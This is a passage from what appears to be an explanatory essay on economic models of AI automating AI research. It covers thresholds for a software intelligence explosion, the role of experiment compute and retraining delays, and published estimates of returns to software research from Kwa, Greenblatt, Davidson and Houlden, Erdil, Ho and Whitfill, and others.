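| Annual compute growth | 2.6-fold until 2029, then slowing from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. By a rough calculation with the middle values, going from 37.5 to 99 percent automation requires about 2 million times as much effective compute. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. Slower compute growth after 2029 adds some time.

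Automation contributes little to research effort in this model. The middle of Kwa's ranges gives an α of about 0.21. Automating 99 percent of the tasks makes 100 times as much labor available for each remaining task, but this multiplies research effort by only 100^0.21, or about 2.6. Most of the growth in research effort comes from compute, which is why labor's share has little effect on the date.

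β matters more. Every simulation starts with software efficiency growing 5-fold a year, but β determines where growth goes from there. If research effort keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, as it does at first with middle values and no further automation, software growth tends toward 15-fold a year at β = 0.3, 5-fold at 0.5 and 2.4-fold at 0.9. Kwa finds that a β of 0.9 moves the median date to 2034. Only the combination of a high β and unusually slow automation pushes it beyond 2036.

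Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. Removing the model's complicated parts changes the date of near-full automation by only a few years. This is useful evidence about those parts but weaker evidence about the real world, because Kwa's simpler model shares many of the original's guesses. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the simpler model and sees little prospect of testing it on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

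METR's later estimate for Anthropic, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress, is hard to fit into the model. If overall progress means growth in effective compute, and compute grows at its usual rate, software progress would have to be about 2.1 times as fast. To cause this, AI would already have to automate about 97 percent of research tasks at the middle value of α, or about 88 percent at the top of the range. Kwa estimated 25 to 50 percent for January. If the Anthropic estimate is close, labor probably counts for more than Kwa assumed, or AI also improves research in ways the model omits, such as better choices of experiments.

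### Gradual automation before full automation

Some forecasts begin when AI can do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden apply the whole initial speed-up at that point. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected in 2026 that earlier AI systems would already have used up part of the gain. Full automation is a large jump from unaided human research, but a much smaller one from the AI-assisted research the lab was doing six months before.

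In the standard equation, progress after full automation depends on how gradually AI's contribution arrives. Suppose human effort doubles every year and AI eventually multiplies effort by ten. If the whole increase arrives at once, the lab makes 3.5 trend-years of progress in the following year. If the multiplier instead rises exponentially from 1 to 10 over the two years before full automation and then stays there, the lab makes only 1.8 trend-years of progress in the year after full automation. In both cases the lab is ten times as fast as unaided humans would be at the same frontier, but in the gradual case its pace at the moment of full automation is only 2.6 times the old trend.

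With gradual automation, some of the progress happens before full automation. This weakens the claim that progress leaps forward at that point, but it doesn't reduce the total. Over the two years of rising automation and the year after, the lab with gradual automation makes 5.8 trend-years of progress, compared with 5.5 for the lab whose automation jumps suddenly after two years.

Greenblatt roughly corrected Davidson and Houlden's model by lowering the initial speed-up, measuring fully automated research against research using the AI available eight months earlier. With Greenblatt's own parameter guesses, the model then gives about 2.5 years of progress in the first year. The eight-month interval is a judgment call. If a lab's AI had improved slowly before full automation, more of the gain would have come before that point, so a longer interval might suit it better. A sudden breakthrough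 would leave more of the gain for the first year.

As a check, Greenblatt looked at a trajectory from the AI Futures Model that falls just short of a software intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed supply of compute. In it, the year after full automation brings slightly more than two years of progress, and the speed-up over unaided humans rises from 24-fold to 270-fold. AI takes slightly less than a year to go from being able to do all AI research to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

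The two results are close, but neither is a precise forecast. Greenblatt suspects the AI Futures Model underestimates the gain, because it gives AI's speed and numbers almost no value outside coding. A lab with abundant labor could also move into research that needs less compute. But compute may be growing more slowly by then, so a year of "normal" progress would contain less improvement than it does today. Davidson built the speed-up calculator partly in response to Greenblatt's argument, but the calculator assumes compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate.

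### Growing inputs, double counting and shifting baselines

The historical trend in software efficiency includes the effects of growing inputs. Greenblatt estimates that AI companies have recently tripled their staff each year while expanding compute about fourfold. After allowing for a shrinking pool of talent, onboarding and crowding, he estimates that the extra staff helped about as much as making existing employees work 1.3 times as fast. On that view, experiments on a rapidly growing supply of chips drove most of the progress.

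Multiplying the trend by an AI speed-up assumes that human labor and compute keep growing as they have. Kwa expects growth in both to slow after 2029. With the middle values of his ranges and β = 0.5, the growth rates he assumes for 2030 would alone reduce the long-run growth of software efficiency from 5-fold to 2.7-fold a year if automation stopped increasing. A forecaster who multiplied the 5-fold trend would therefore include growth in labor and compute that Kwa does not expect.

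The opposite mistake is to count diminishing returns twice. A forecaster might take a human-only time of 19 years, which already includes rising difficulty, and then reduce the multiplier of 25 because ideas are getting harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland seem to make a small version of this mistake. By their own reasoning, superintelligence should have about 18 times the multiplier of a superintelligent AI researcher, but they reduce this to 8 times because they expect the returns to research to fall. Falling returns belong in the human-only time because they make superintelligence take longer to build without making it less capable once it exists. With 18 instead of 8, the last gap would take 0.12 years instead of 0.16, a difference of about two weeks.

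A forecast based on an observed speed-up can also count diminishing returns twice. If a lab's software efficiency is growing twice as fast as before, that growth rate already reflects any difficulty added by past discoveries. Reducing the rate again for those discoveries would be wrong, but the forecast still has to account for the difficulty that new discoveries will add.

Forecasters also have to use the same baseline throughout. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. A progress multiplier compares it with the rate unaided humans would achieve at the current frontier, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

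Until August 2026, the forecasters calibrated the AI Futures Model on the wrong assumption that AI was not yet speeding up progress. Lifland and colleagues explain that AI was already speeding up research, so effective compute had grown more than the forecasters assumed. They had therefore underestimated how much effective compute AI needed for each improvement in ability, which made later milestones arrive too early in the simulations.

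The gap between the two baselines can be large. If human effort and the AI multiplier both double every year, with the multiplier starting at 1, then after two years the lab is 4 times as fast as unaided humans but only 1.9 times as fast as the old trend. Suppose the next milestone would take the human workforce at that point eight years without AI. The forecast should divide by 4, which gives two years if nothing else changes, because dividing by 1.9 would give more than four years.

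## When better AI can outrun diminishing returns

Once AI does all the research on its own algorithms, every gain in software efficiency also adds to the research workforce. A lab that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling takes more effort than the last, but the lab also has more labor to put into it. Progress accelerates if research effort grows faster than the effort each doubling requires.

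### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose that AI does all the research, that compute is fixed and that labor is the only input. Labor is then proportional to S, so research effort is proportional to S^λ. With k as a constant, the standard equation becomes

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Doublings get shorter if r = λ/β is above 1 and longer if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, S grows exponentially.

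If r is 1.5, then by definition doubling cumulative research input brings 1.5 doublings of S, which makes the AI workforce 2.8 times as large. The next doubling of cumulative input takes only twice as much research, so the larger workforce finishes it sooner.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, which puts r above the threshold, and the first doubling of S takes a month. Each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes nine days, and S rises about a thousandfold in 5.8 months. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The tenth takes three and a half months, and all ten take 20 months.

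In the first case, infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 months. The equation therefore has a singularity, a date at which S becomes infinite. Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual claim is that the equation fits well over a large range of S before some limit applies.

On a steady trend, S grows r times as fast as research input, so we can estimate r from past growth rates. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional test. Under this test, progress should accelerate after full automation if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. This assumes that past returns still apply when AI supplies the labor, an assumption that would be wrong if Trammell's ceiling on parallel research is low.

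### How experiment compute raises the bar

AI researchers also need experiment compute, and the supply of chips does not grow with S. If labor's exponent is α and compute is fixed, research effort is proportional to S^(λα), and

growth rate of S = k × S^(λα−β)

Progress now accelerates only if αr is above 1, so r has to exceed 2 if labor and compute have equal weight, and 3 if labor's weight is a third. In the example with an r of 1.5, giving compute half the weight makes each doubling take 1.07 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times, so ten doublings take 14 months instead of 5.8.

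Including fixed compute in the model can reverse a forecast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that, after full automation, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. But if fixed compute has half the weight, progress speeds up only when r is above 2, so it would slow down for all of those values. Chan and colleagues treat compute as a separate bottleneck and consider the evidence on it mixed.

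Both thresholds also assume that α stays constant as AI labor grows. If labor and compute are complements, even a high r can't keep progress accelerating unless AI also learns more from each experiment. In the AI Futures Model, for example, progress can accelerate through research taste alone if taste improves faster than difficulty rises.

### Faster progress below the threshold

If αr is below 1 and compute is fixed, growth fades after full automation. If compute keeps growing, software progress can settle at a steady rate, and feedback from better software raises that rate.

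Before automation, S settles at a growth rate of

r × [α × growth of labor + (1−α) × growth of compute]

After full automation, labor grows partly because the lab has more chips on which to run AI, and partly because better software gets more research out of each chip. The second part is equal to the growth rate of S, which therefore appears on both sides of the equation. Solving for it gives

growth rate of S = r × [α × labor growth from compute + (1−α) × growth of compute]/(1 − αr)

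The feedback multiplies growth by 1/(1−αr). An extra 1 percent of software efficiency adds 1 percent to AI labor, which eventually raises software efficiency by another αr percent, then (αr)² percent, and so on. At αr = 0.5, the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … is 2. At αr = 0.9, it is 10. At αr = 1, every round adds as much as the one before and the sum has no limit, which is why this is also the threshold for acceleration.

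In 2026, Davidson used this factor to estimate how much full automation would speed up progress without a software intelligence explosion. The answer was that software progress would be about 3 to 5 times as fast, and overall AI progress 2 to 3 times as fast. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- Labor and compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, and both grew at the same rate before automation.
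- Compute keeps growing at that rate.
- Growing compute makes AI labor grow twice as fast as human labor did, even without better software, because more chips can run more AI researchers and train better ones.
- Software and compute each account for half of AI progress.

The combined inputs then grow 1.5 times as fast as before, because labor has half the weight and grows twice as fast. The rest of the speed-up depends on αr.

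| | αr = 1/2 | αr = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of inputs, relative to before | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Feedback factor | 2 | 3 |
| Pace of software progress | 3 | 4.5 |
| Pace of overall AI progress | 2 | 2.75 |

The results get very sensitive to αr near the threshold. With αr at 0.9, the same calculation gives software progress 15 times its old pace. The results also depend on compute growth, because after automation all growth in the inputs comes from compute, either directly or through the labor it supports. If compute grew half as fast as before, software progress would be only 1.5 to 2.25 times its old pace.

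These are long-run rates, and the pace just after automation can be different. If full automation initially made software progress eight times as fast, the pace would fall toward 3 or 4.5 times the old trend. If it initially only doubled the pace, progress would speed up toward those same multiples.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast with fixed compute

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far the feedback could go if compute did not grow. They say software has doubled when it improves by as much as having twice as many AI researchers would be worth, which is a broader measure than compute saved. They assume that software, measured this way, has recently doubled every three months, compared with six months for training efficiency. Their r is αr in the notation used here.

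In their model, full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and 30 times as fast. If α is 0.5, λ is 0.6, and λ applies only to the number of workers, the speed-up is 30^0.3 × 30^0.5, or about 15. Their survey-based estimates range from 10 to 28. They chose a lower median of 8 to allow for gains made before full automation.

Their median for αr is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from a historical figure of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to 4 because better training also makes AI more capable and developers keep improving models after the initial training. They then lower it to 1.2 because compute would no longer grow and returns would probably worsen before full automation. These adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold of 1, so whether αr is above 1 depends heavily on judgment.

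The distance to the limits of software is even more uncertain. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10^28 operations to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Allowing for uncertainty, this leaves room for 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible:

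| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
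| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, which puts the limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated research. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so that distance equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. For comparison, the training efficiency of GPT-2 improved about a hundredfold in three years, and Davidson and Houlden know of no gain that is much larger.

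As software approaches its limit, αr falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If αr starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance on a logarithmic scale, and progress then slows even though most of the possible improvement is still ahead. If αr starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for more than half of the distance.

The straight-line decline is a guess. Davidson and Houlden note that returns could worsen much earlier if many of the remaining improvements require huge experiments. Returns could also stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

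They ran the model many times with different values and found about a 40 percent chance of three years of overall AI progress within four months, and a 10 percent chance of ten years of progress in the same period. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major new paradigm or limits that are much further away.

If every parameter has its median value, the pace of software progress rises by only about 30 percent before it starts to fall. The first year brings slightly more than four years of overall AI progress, compared with four at a constant eightfold pace. The feedback does little more than offset the rising difficulty, so nearly all of the gain comes from the initial speed-up. Ten years of progress in one year requires either a higher αr or a larger initial speed-up, as well as limits that are far enough away.

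### Retraining time as a delay

Better software does not improve the AI researchers until the lab updates or replaces the model they run on. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can currently take three months or more. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software initially doubles every 11 days. At that rate, it would double about eight times during a three-month run.

Davidson and Houlden consider a lab that uses some of its software gains to shorten training. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, training has to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. If software would otherwise have to double five times for the pace to double, it now has to double six times. This barely changes their results. The chance of three years of progress within one year is 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without it. The adjustment also makes slowdowns gentler, because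 the lab can return to longer training runs when progress slows.

This is reassuring only if training can keep getting shorter. The adjustment also applies only to changes in pace after full automation, because the initial speed-up is assumed to account for training time already. Chan and colleagues note that labs can repeatedly improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, but it is unclear how much they can gain this way.

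A fixed delay would matter much more. In the earlier example with an r of 1.5, suppose the lab can update its AI researchers only once every three months. S then rises 4.2-fold in the first quarter, 5.9-fold in the second, 9.7-fold in the third, and 20-fold in the fourth. S reaches 25 after six months, compared with 1,800 if every improvement took effect at once. Growth still accelerates, and S reaches about 4,800 after a year, but there is no longer a singularity at 7.7 months.

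Ord shows that this holds generally. The "generation time" is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. If it can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so S can't become infinite however much each round adds. A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many add up to a finite period.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model meets this condition. In it, AI researchers double the speed of computer chips, which makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so the singularity comes after four years.

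Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to be able to approach zero. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but designing better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making equipment could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably soon run out of improvements.

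Ord therefore suggests a different course for an explosion, in which the growth rate first rises as AI replaces slower human work and shortens the loop. Growth then settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off as AI nears its limits. The second stage would not count as a software intelligence explosion in the strict sense, because progress is no longer accelerating. But Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of human-only progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

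In the standard equation, a value of αr above 1 guarantees a singularity. In Ord's more general model, measurements of r over a limited period are evidence about whether progress will explode, but they can't settle the question, because later returns or a minimum generation time could change the outcome. Ord recommends that labs also measure and report their generation times.

### Tadepalli's separate conditions for efficiency and capability

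The threshold αr = 1 applies once AI can do all the research. Tadepalli looks at the period when humans still do some of it. During this period, AI can improve in efficiency, by producing more research per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and in capability, by learning to do a larger share of the tasks. Each has its own return to research, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1.

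Efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough to outrun diminishing returns, because faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI labor becomes abundant, but the tasks that still need humans increasingly hold back research. If only capability does, the lab spreads its AI labor over more and more tasks, but the total supply of that labor grows too slowly.

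The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labor. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 92 percent a year and research labor by 86 percent, both with continuous compounding, so the return is 1.07. The efficiency estimate is based mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen. This kind of efficiency is the relevant one because it determines how many AI researchers a lab can run.

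Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete and assumes AI can do every research task up to a certain length. Given the estimated mix of short and long tasks, each doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that humans still do. Excluding the part of the trend that came from growing compute, the capability return is 3.45.

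The capability condition holds in 85 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, the efficiency condition in 56 percent, and both in 49 percent. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth lead to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw from rough ranges meant to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck is more robust because it depends only on which return is lower.

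The model also leaves out experiment compute. If experiments had half the weight in research, and their compute had grown as fast as research labor, the efficiency return with compute fixed would be only about 0.54. On the other hand, the model treats AI with better research taste than any human as merely more efficient at the same tasks, so it can't represent an explosion driven mainly by better choices of research direction.

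### Feedback from other research fields

Research fields that could not sustain an acceleration alone may sustain one together. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and AI labor is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If r is 0.6 in each field and labor is the only input, doubling cumulative research in both adds 0.6 doublings of AI labor through software and another 0.6 through chips. The total of 1.2 is above the threshold of 1, so progress accelerates in both fields.

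Davidson and colleagues develop a general version of this idea, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Their model also includes an economic feedback loop, where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and just 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. An r below the threshold for software alone therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth.

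Other fields may be too slow to help much at first. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, while a lab can use better software almost immediately. By Ord's argument, such delays would prevent a literal singularity and could postpone the acceleration. The returns to software research probably matter most in the first year or two after full automation.

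## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

Researchers cannot observe the returns to research, r, directly, so they infer them from past growth in software efficiency and research input. Their central estimates for different kinds of software range from about 0.8 to 3.5, and most of the uncertainty intervals include 1. The estimates also mix the effects of labor and compute, which is a problem because only labor would grow quickly after full automation if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

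### Dividing one growth rate by another

On a steady trend, software efficiency grows r times as fast as research input, so

r = growth rate of S / growth rate of research input

In computer vision, the compute needed to train a model to a given performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. With continuous compounding, that is efficiency growth of 92 percent a year. The number of researchers publishing in the field grew about 64 percent a year, so r is 92/64, or about 1.45.

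Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and use the open-source chess program Stockfish to show how it can go wrong. Stockfish has unusually good data because its developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. In this analysis, 99 rating points equal a doubling of computing power, and research input is the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a shared platform where developers try out proposed changes. Software efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, which gives a naive r of 2.4.

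They then fitted the full equation to 255 observations from 2013 to 2024, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps. The best fit has a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r is about 0.83, roughly a third of the naive figure. With that r, 23 percent annual growth in testing can sustain only 19 percent annual growth in S. According to the fitted equation, Stockfish improved faster than this mainly because its early gains were easy. The naive method instead treats all of the progress as a result of the growth in testing.

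The naive method would overstate r for AI in the same way if S is still growing faster than its long-run rate. It would understate r if labs have only recently begun to expand research faster, because S takes time to respond.

The standard error of the Stockfish estimate is 0.15, so a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1 and includes values above 1. The data are fairly good evidence that testing had some effect on progress (p = 0.004). But developers may have run more tests when their ideas looked promising, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. Each test requires a developer's idea and computing time, so this r is not a return to labor alone.

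### Estimates for other kinds of software

For four other areas, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement. They measured research input by counting authors in OpenAlex, a database of publications. They first assumed a 90 percent chance that r lay between 0.03 and 37, then used the growth rates to narrow that range.

| Software | Period | Time for S to double | Naive r | Estimated r | 90 percent interval |
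|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Each estimate depends on a single growth rate, which is too little data to check whether the equation fits. The highest estimate is also among the least reliable. Its two-year doubling time comes from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a study's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

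The individual exponents are much less certain than r. For computer vision, the 90 percent interval for β runs from 0.2 to 4.1, because crowding is hard to tell apart from rising difficulty, as described earlier. Erdil and colleagues found an extreme case in the US data that Bloom and colleagues used, where productivity and research input have a correlation of 0.974. Those 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the two exponents.

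In a 2024 companion article, Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because the data for it are the best. Epoch AI finds it very plausible that r is above 1 for software, but does not see strong evidence that software progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas.

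The estimates for these areas also measure different things. The computer vision figure concerns the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much experience a system needs. But the feedback loop in the simple model depends on how many AI researchers a lab can run on its chips.

### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to correct for some of these differences in their March 2025 analysis for Forethought. They consider computer vision the most relevant of the five areas. They add a rough estimate for algorithms in general, whose median efficiency improved 28 percent a year on large problems. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7 percent a year, so r would be about 4.

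Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about that last figure, and the underlying data give another reason for it. Nearly half of the algorithm types barely improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. Growth rates therefore differ sharply between types near the median, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could give a very different r.

They then adjust their estimate upward twice, each time by a factor of up to 2. The first adjustment is for fine-tuning, methods that let a model generate text faster, and other gains that multiply those from better training. The second is for new capabilities, which efficiency measures largely miss. Like Davidson and Houlden, they convert these capabilities into extra AI researchers. Their best guess for r after both adjustments is about 1 to 4.

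Holding hardware fixed lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. Researchers could no longer rely on added hardware to run more experiments each year, or make the easy improvements that become available when hardware reaches a new scale. But more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

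Forethought concludes that accelerating progress on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely". This conclusion depends heavily on its upward adjustments. Halving the computer vision estimate of 1.4 to account for fixed hardware, as Forethought does with its own range, gives 0.7. Raising it back above 1 requires gains from capabilities or post-training that nobody has measured well.

### An estimate from OpenAI's labor and compute

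In late 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models. When they measured research input by the number of published papers, their central estimate was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90 percent interval was above 1. However, λ was also above 1 in the estimates based on papers, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles research effort. They consider this unrealistic but hope the ratio r is more reliable than the separate exponents.

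Their second method uses OpenAI's own labor and compute since it released ChatGPT in late 2022. It starts from these continuous growth rates:

- Software efficiency grew 110 percent a year, or about 3-fold.
- Compute spending grew 130 percent a year, or about 3.7-fold.
- Staff grew 85 percent a year, or about 2.3-fold.

They give compute a weight of two thirds, based on its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59 percent. It rises to about 75 percent if the calculation covers only research staff, adds their equity and uses a broader definition of research. The result is

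r = 1.1 / (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85) = 0.96

With compute fixed, αr is the number to compare with 1, and it equals 0.96/3, or 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction brings all their estimates below 1, including those based on papers.

An input's share of the budget equals its weight in research only under competitive markets, where the lab buys inputs until another dollar spent on either one adds the same amount of research. The share and the weight would differ for a lab that cannot get as many chips as it wants.

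### Separating labor from compute

Labor and compute have both grown fast and fairly steadily, so how much each contributed cannot be determined from the historical trend. The trend gives only one equation for two unknowns, r and α: the earlier formula for steady growth before automation. If labor has a low weight, most past progress came from compute, and AI labor alone will achieve little. If labor has a high weight, the same history implies strong returns to labor.

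The growth rate of S is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that the usual figure of 3-fold a year is too low, and predicts that using its own best guess of 10-fold would raise r several-fold. The change would roughly double r, because r depends on the logarithm of annual growth, and the logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times that of 3.

The table shows αr across the essay's 80 percent range for growth in S, using OpenAI's growth in labor and compute throughout.

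| Annual growth in S | Labor weight of 1/3 | Labor weight of 1/2 | Labor weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 3-fold | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.67 | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| 50-fold | 1.13 | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Determining α requires evidence about what happens when one input changes and the other does not, so more years of the same trend would not be enough. Whitfill and Wu looked for such evidence in labs' spending, but the two versions of their analysis produced opposite results.

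In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed, partly from poll responses, that researchers would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, this gives compute a weight of 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and leaves 0.6 for labor.

Greenblatt also estimated that S had grown about 3.5-fold a year and hardware 4-fold. Headcount had roughly tripled each year, but average quality had fallen, so Greenblatt counted this as a doubling of labor and reduced it to 1.6-fold for crowding. The first version of the calculation contained an error, which Greenblatt acknowledged. The corrected version is

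r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) = 1.5

Multiplying r by labor's weight of 0.6 gives an αr of 0.9. If S grew 4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, αr would be 0.99. If researchers with a tenth of the compute worked 3 times slower instead of 2.5 times slower, αr would be 0.72.

The αr estimate of 0.9 also assumes that doubling training efficiency doubles the labor AI can supply. Davidson argued that it produces about two doublings of labor, because a lab can use the gain to train more capable models as well as to run more copies. Small machine learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings from greater capability, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Two doublings would raise αr from 0.9 to 1.8.

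Greenblatt's approach improves on fitting the trend alone because it estimates what would happen if only compute changed. But that estimate is a guess about researchers' behavior, and the conversion from training efficiency to AI labor is just as important. Depending on which reasonable conversion is used, the same history implies returns above or below the threshold.

### What headcounts leave out

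Counting researchers gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading scientist. If headcount triples each year while quality-adjusted labor only doubles, headcount overstates the growth rate of labor by more than half, which makes the estimated r too low.

The choice of which researchers to count also affects the estimates. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow group can grow much faster than the wider field because it starts from a lower base. Ideas also spread between groups. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature that researchers adopted for language models from computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who developed them, and counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out academics whose work OpenAI uses.

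Including academia would probably raise r, because its labor and compute have grown more slowly than those of AI companies. But the increase would be small if most ideas from outside the companies fail at the scale of frontier models.

Leaving out spending on data could instead bias estimates of r upward. Epoch AI considers better training data a likely source of most software progress and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. Counts of authors or lab staff leave out many of the people who write and check this data. If spending on them has grown faster than the number of research staff, total input has grown faster than measured, and the true r is lower.

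All of these histories also concern human researchers. The standard equation came from economies in which research input grew a few percent a year, while full automation could increase AI labor by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill would not be surprised if the equation failed under those conditions. They add that past data provide little evidence of how many ordinary researchers it takes to match a smarter one.

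### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Some of the measured growth in S may come from old improvements that save more compute in larger training runs. If the trend in the earlier comparison of the transformer with the LSTM continued while training compute grew 4-fold a year, the switch from LSTMs to transformers would by itself multiply S by about 1.8 every year.

That would account for about half of the total if S grows 3-fold a year, and a quarter if it grows 10-fold. The r for new discoveries would be lower by the same proportion. This part of the growth would also stop if training runs stopped getting bigger, even if the lab had plenty of compute for experiments.

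*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimates how much compute algorithmic improvements save. According to Epoch AI, extrapolating the results to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold over the LSTM. Most of this comes from switching to the transformer and from better balancing model size with the amount of training data. The other improvements in the study add little and save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

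The study's largest experiments used 10^18 operations, so its estimate for 10^23 extrapolates by five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out improvements made after the initial training and relies on earlier literature for its figure for the gains from better data. Its estimate at 10^23 operations implies that efficiency grows 2.23-fold a year, well below the essay's best guess of 10-fold.

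Better data could explain some of the difference. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. But some gains from data depend on larger models. Developers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to imitate a larger one called BERT, and it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. This looks like a 33-fold rise in S, but it was possible only because BERT already existed.

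The essay concludes that existing models overstate the returns to research effort, because none of them treats larger training runs as a source of software progress. Its author now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely but still possible, since AI researchers might find improvements that save a lot of compute at a fixed scale, or make large gains by improving data.

Davidson and Houlden make a rough correction for this effect. In image recognition, one estimate found that training efficiency doubled every nine months, but an OpenAI estimate that held the level of performance fixed found a doubling every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16, which lowers it from 3 to 1.7 on the way to their final median of 1.2. The adjustment is sensible, but it comes from older image models, and the right correction for current language models could be quite different.

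### How much the forecast depends on r

The table converts the main estimates to one notation. The r column applies when labor and compute grow together, and the αr column applies when compute is fixed.

| Source | What S measures | β | r | αr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Open Philanthropy report (2023) | Training efficiency | 0.8 | 1.25 | not separated |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024), chess | Efficiency when running | 0.48 | 0.83 | not separated |
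| Erdil and colleagues (2024), computer vision | Training efficiency | 1.0 | 1.4 | not separated |
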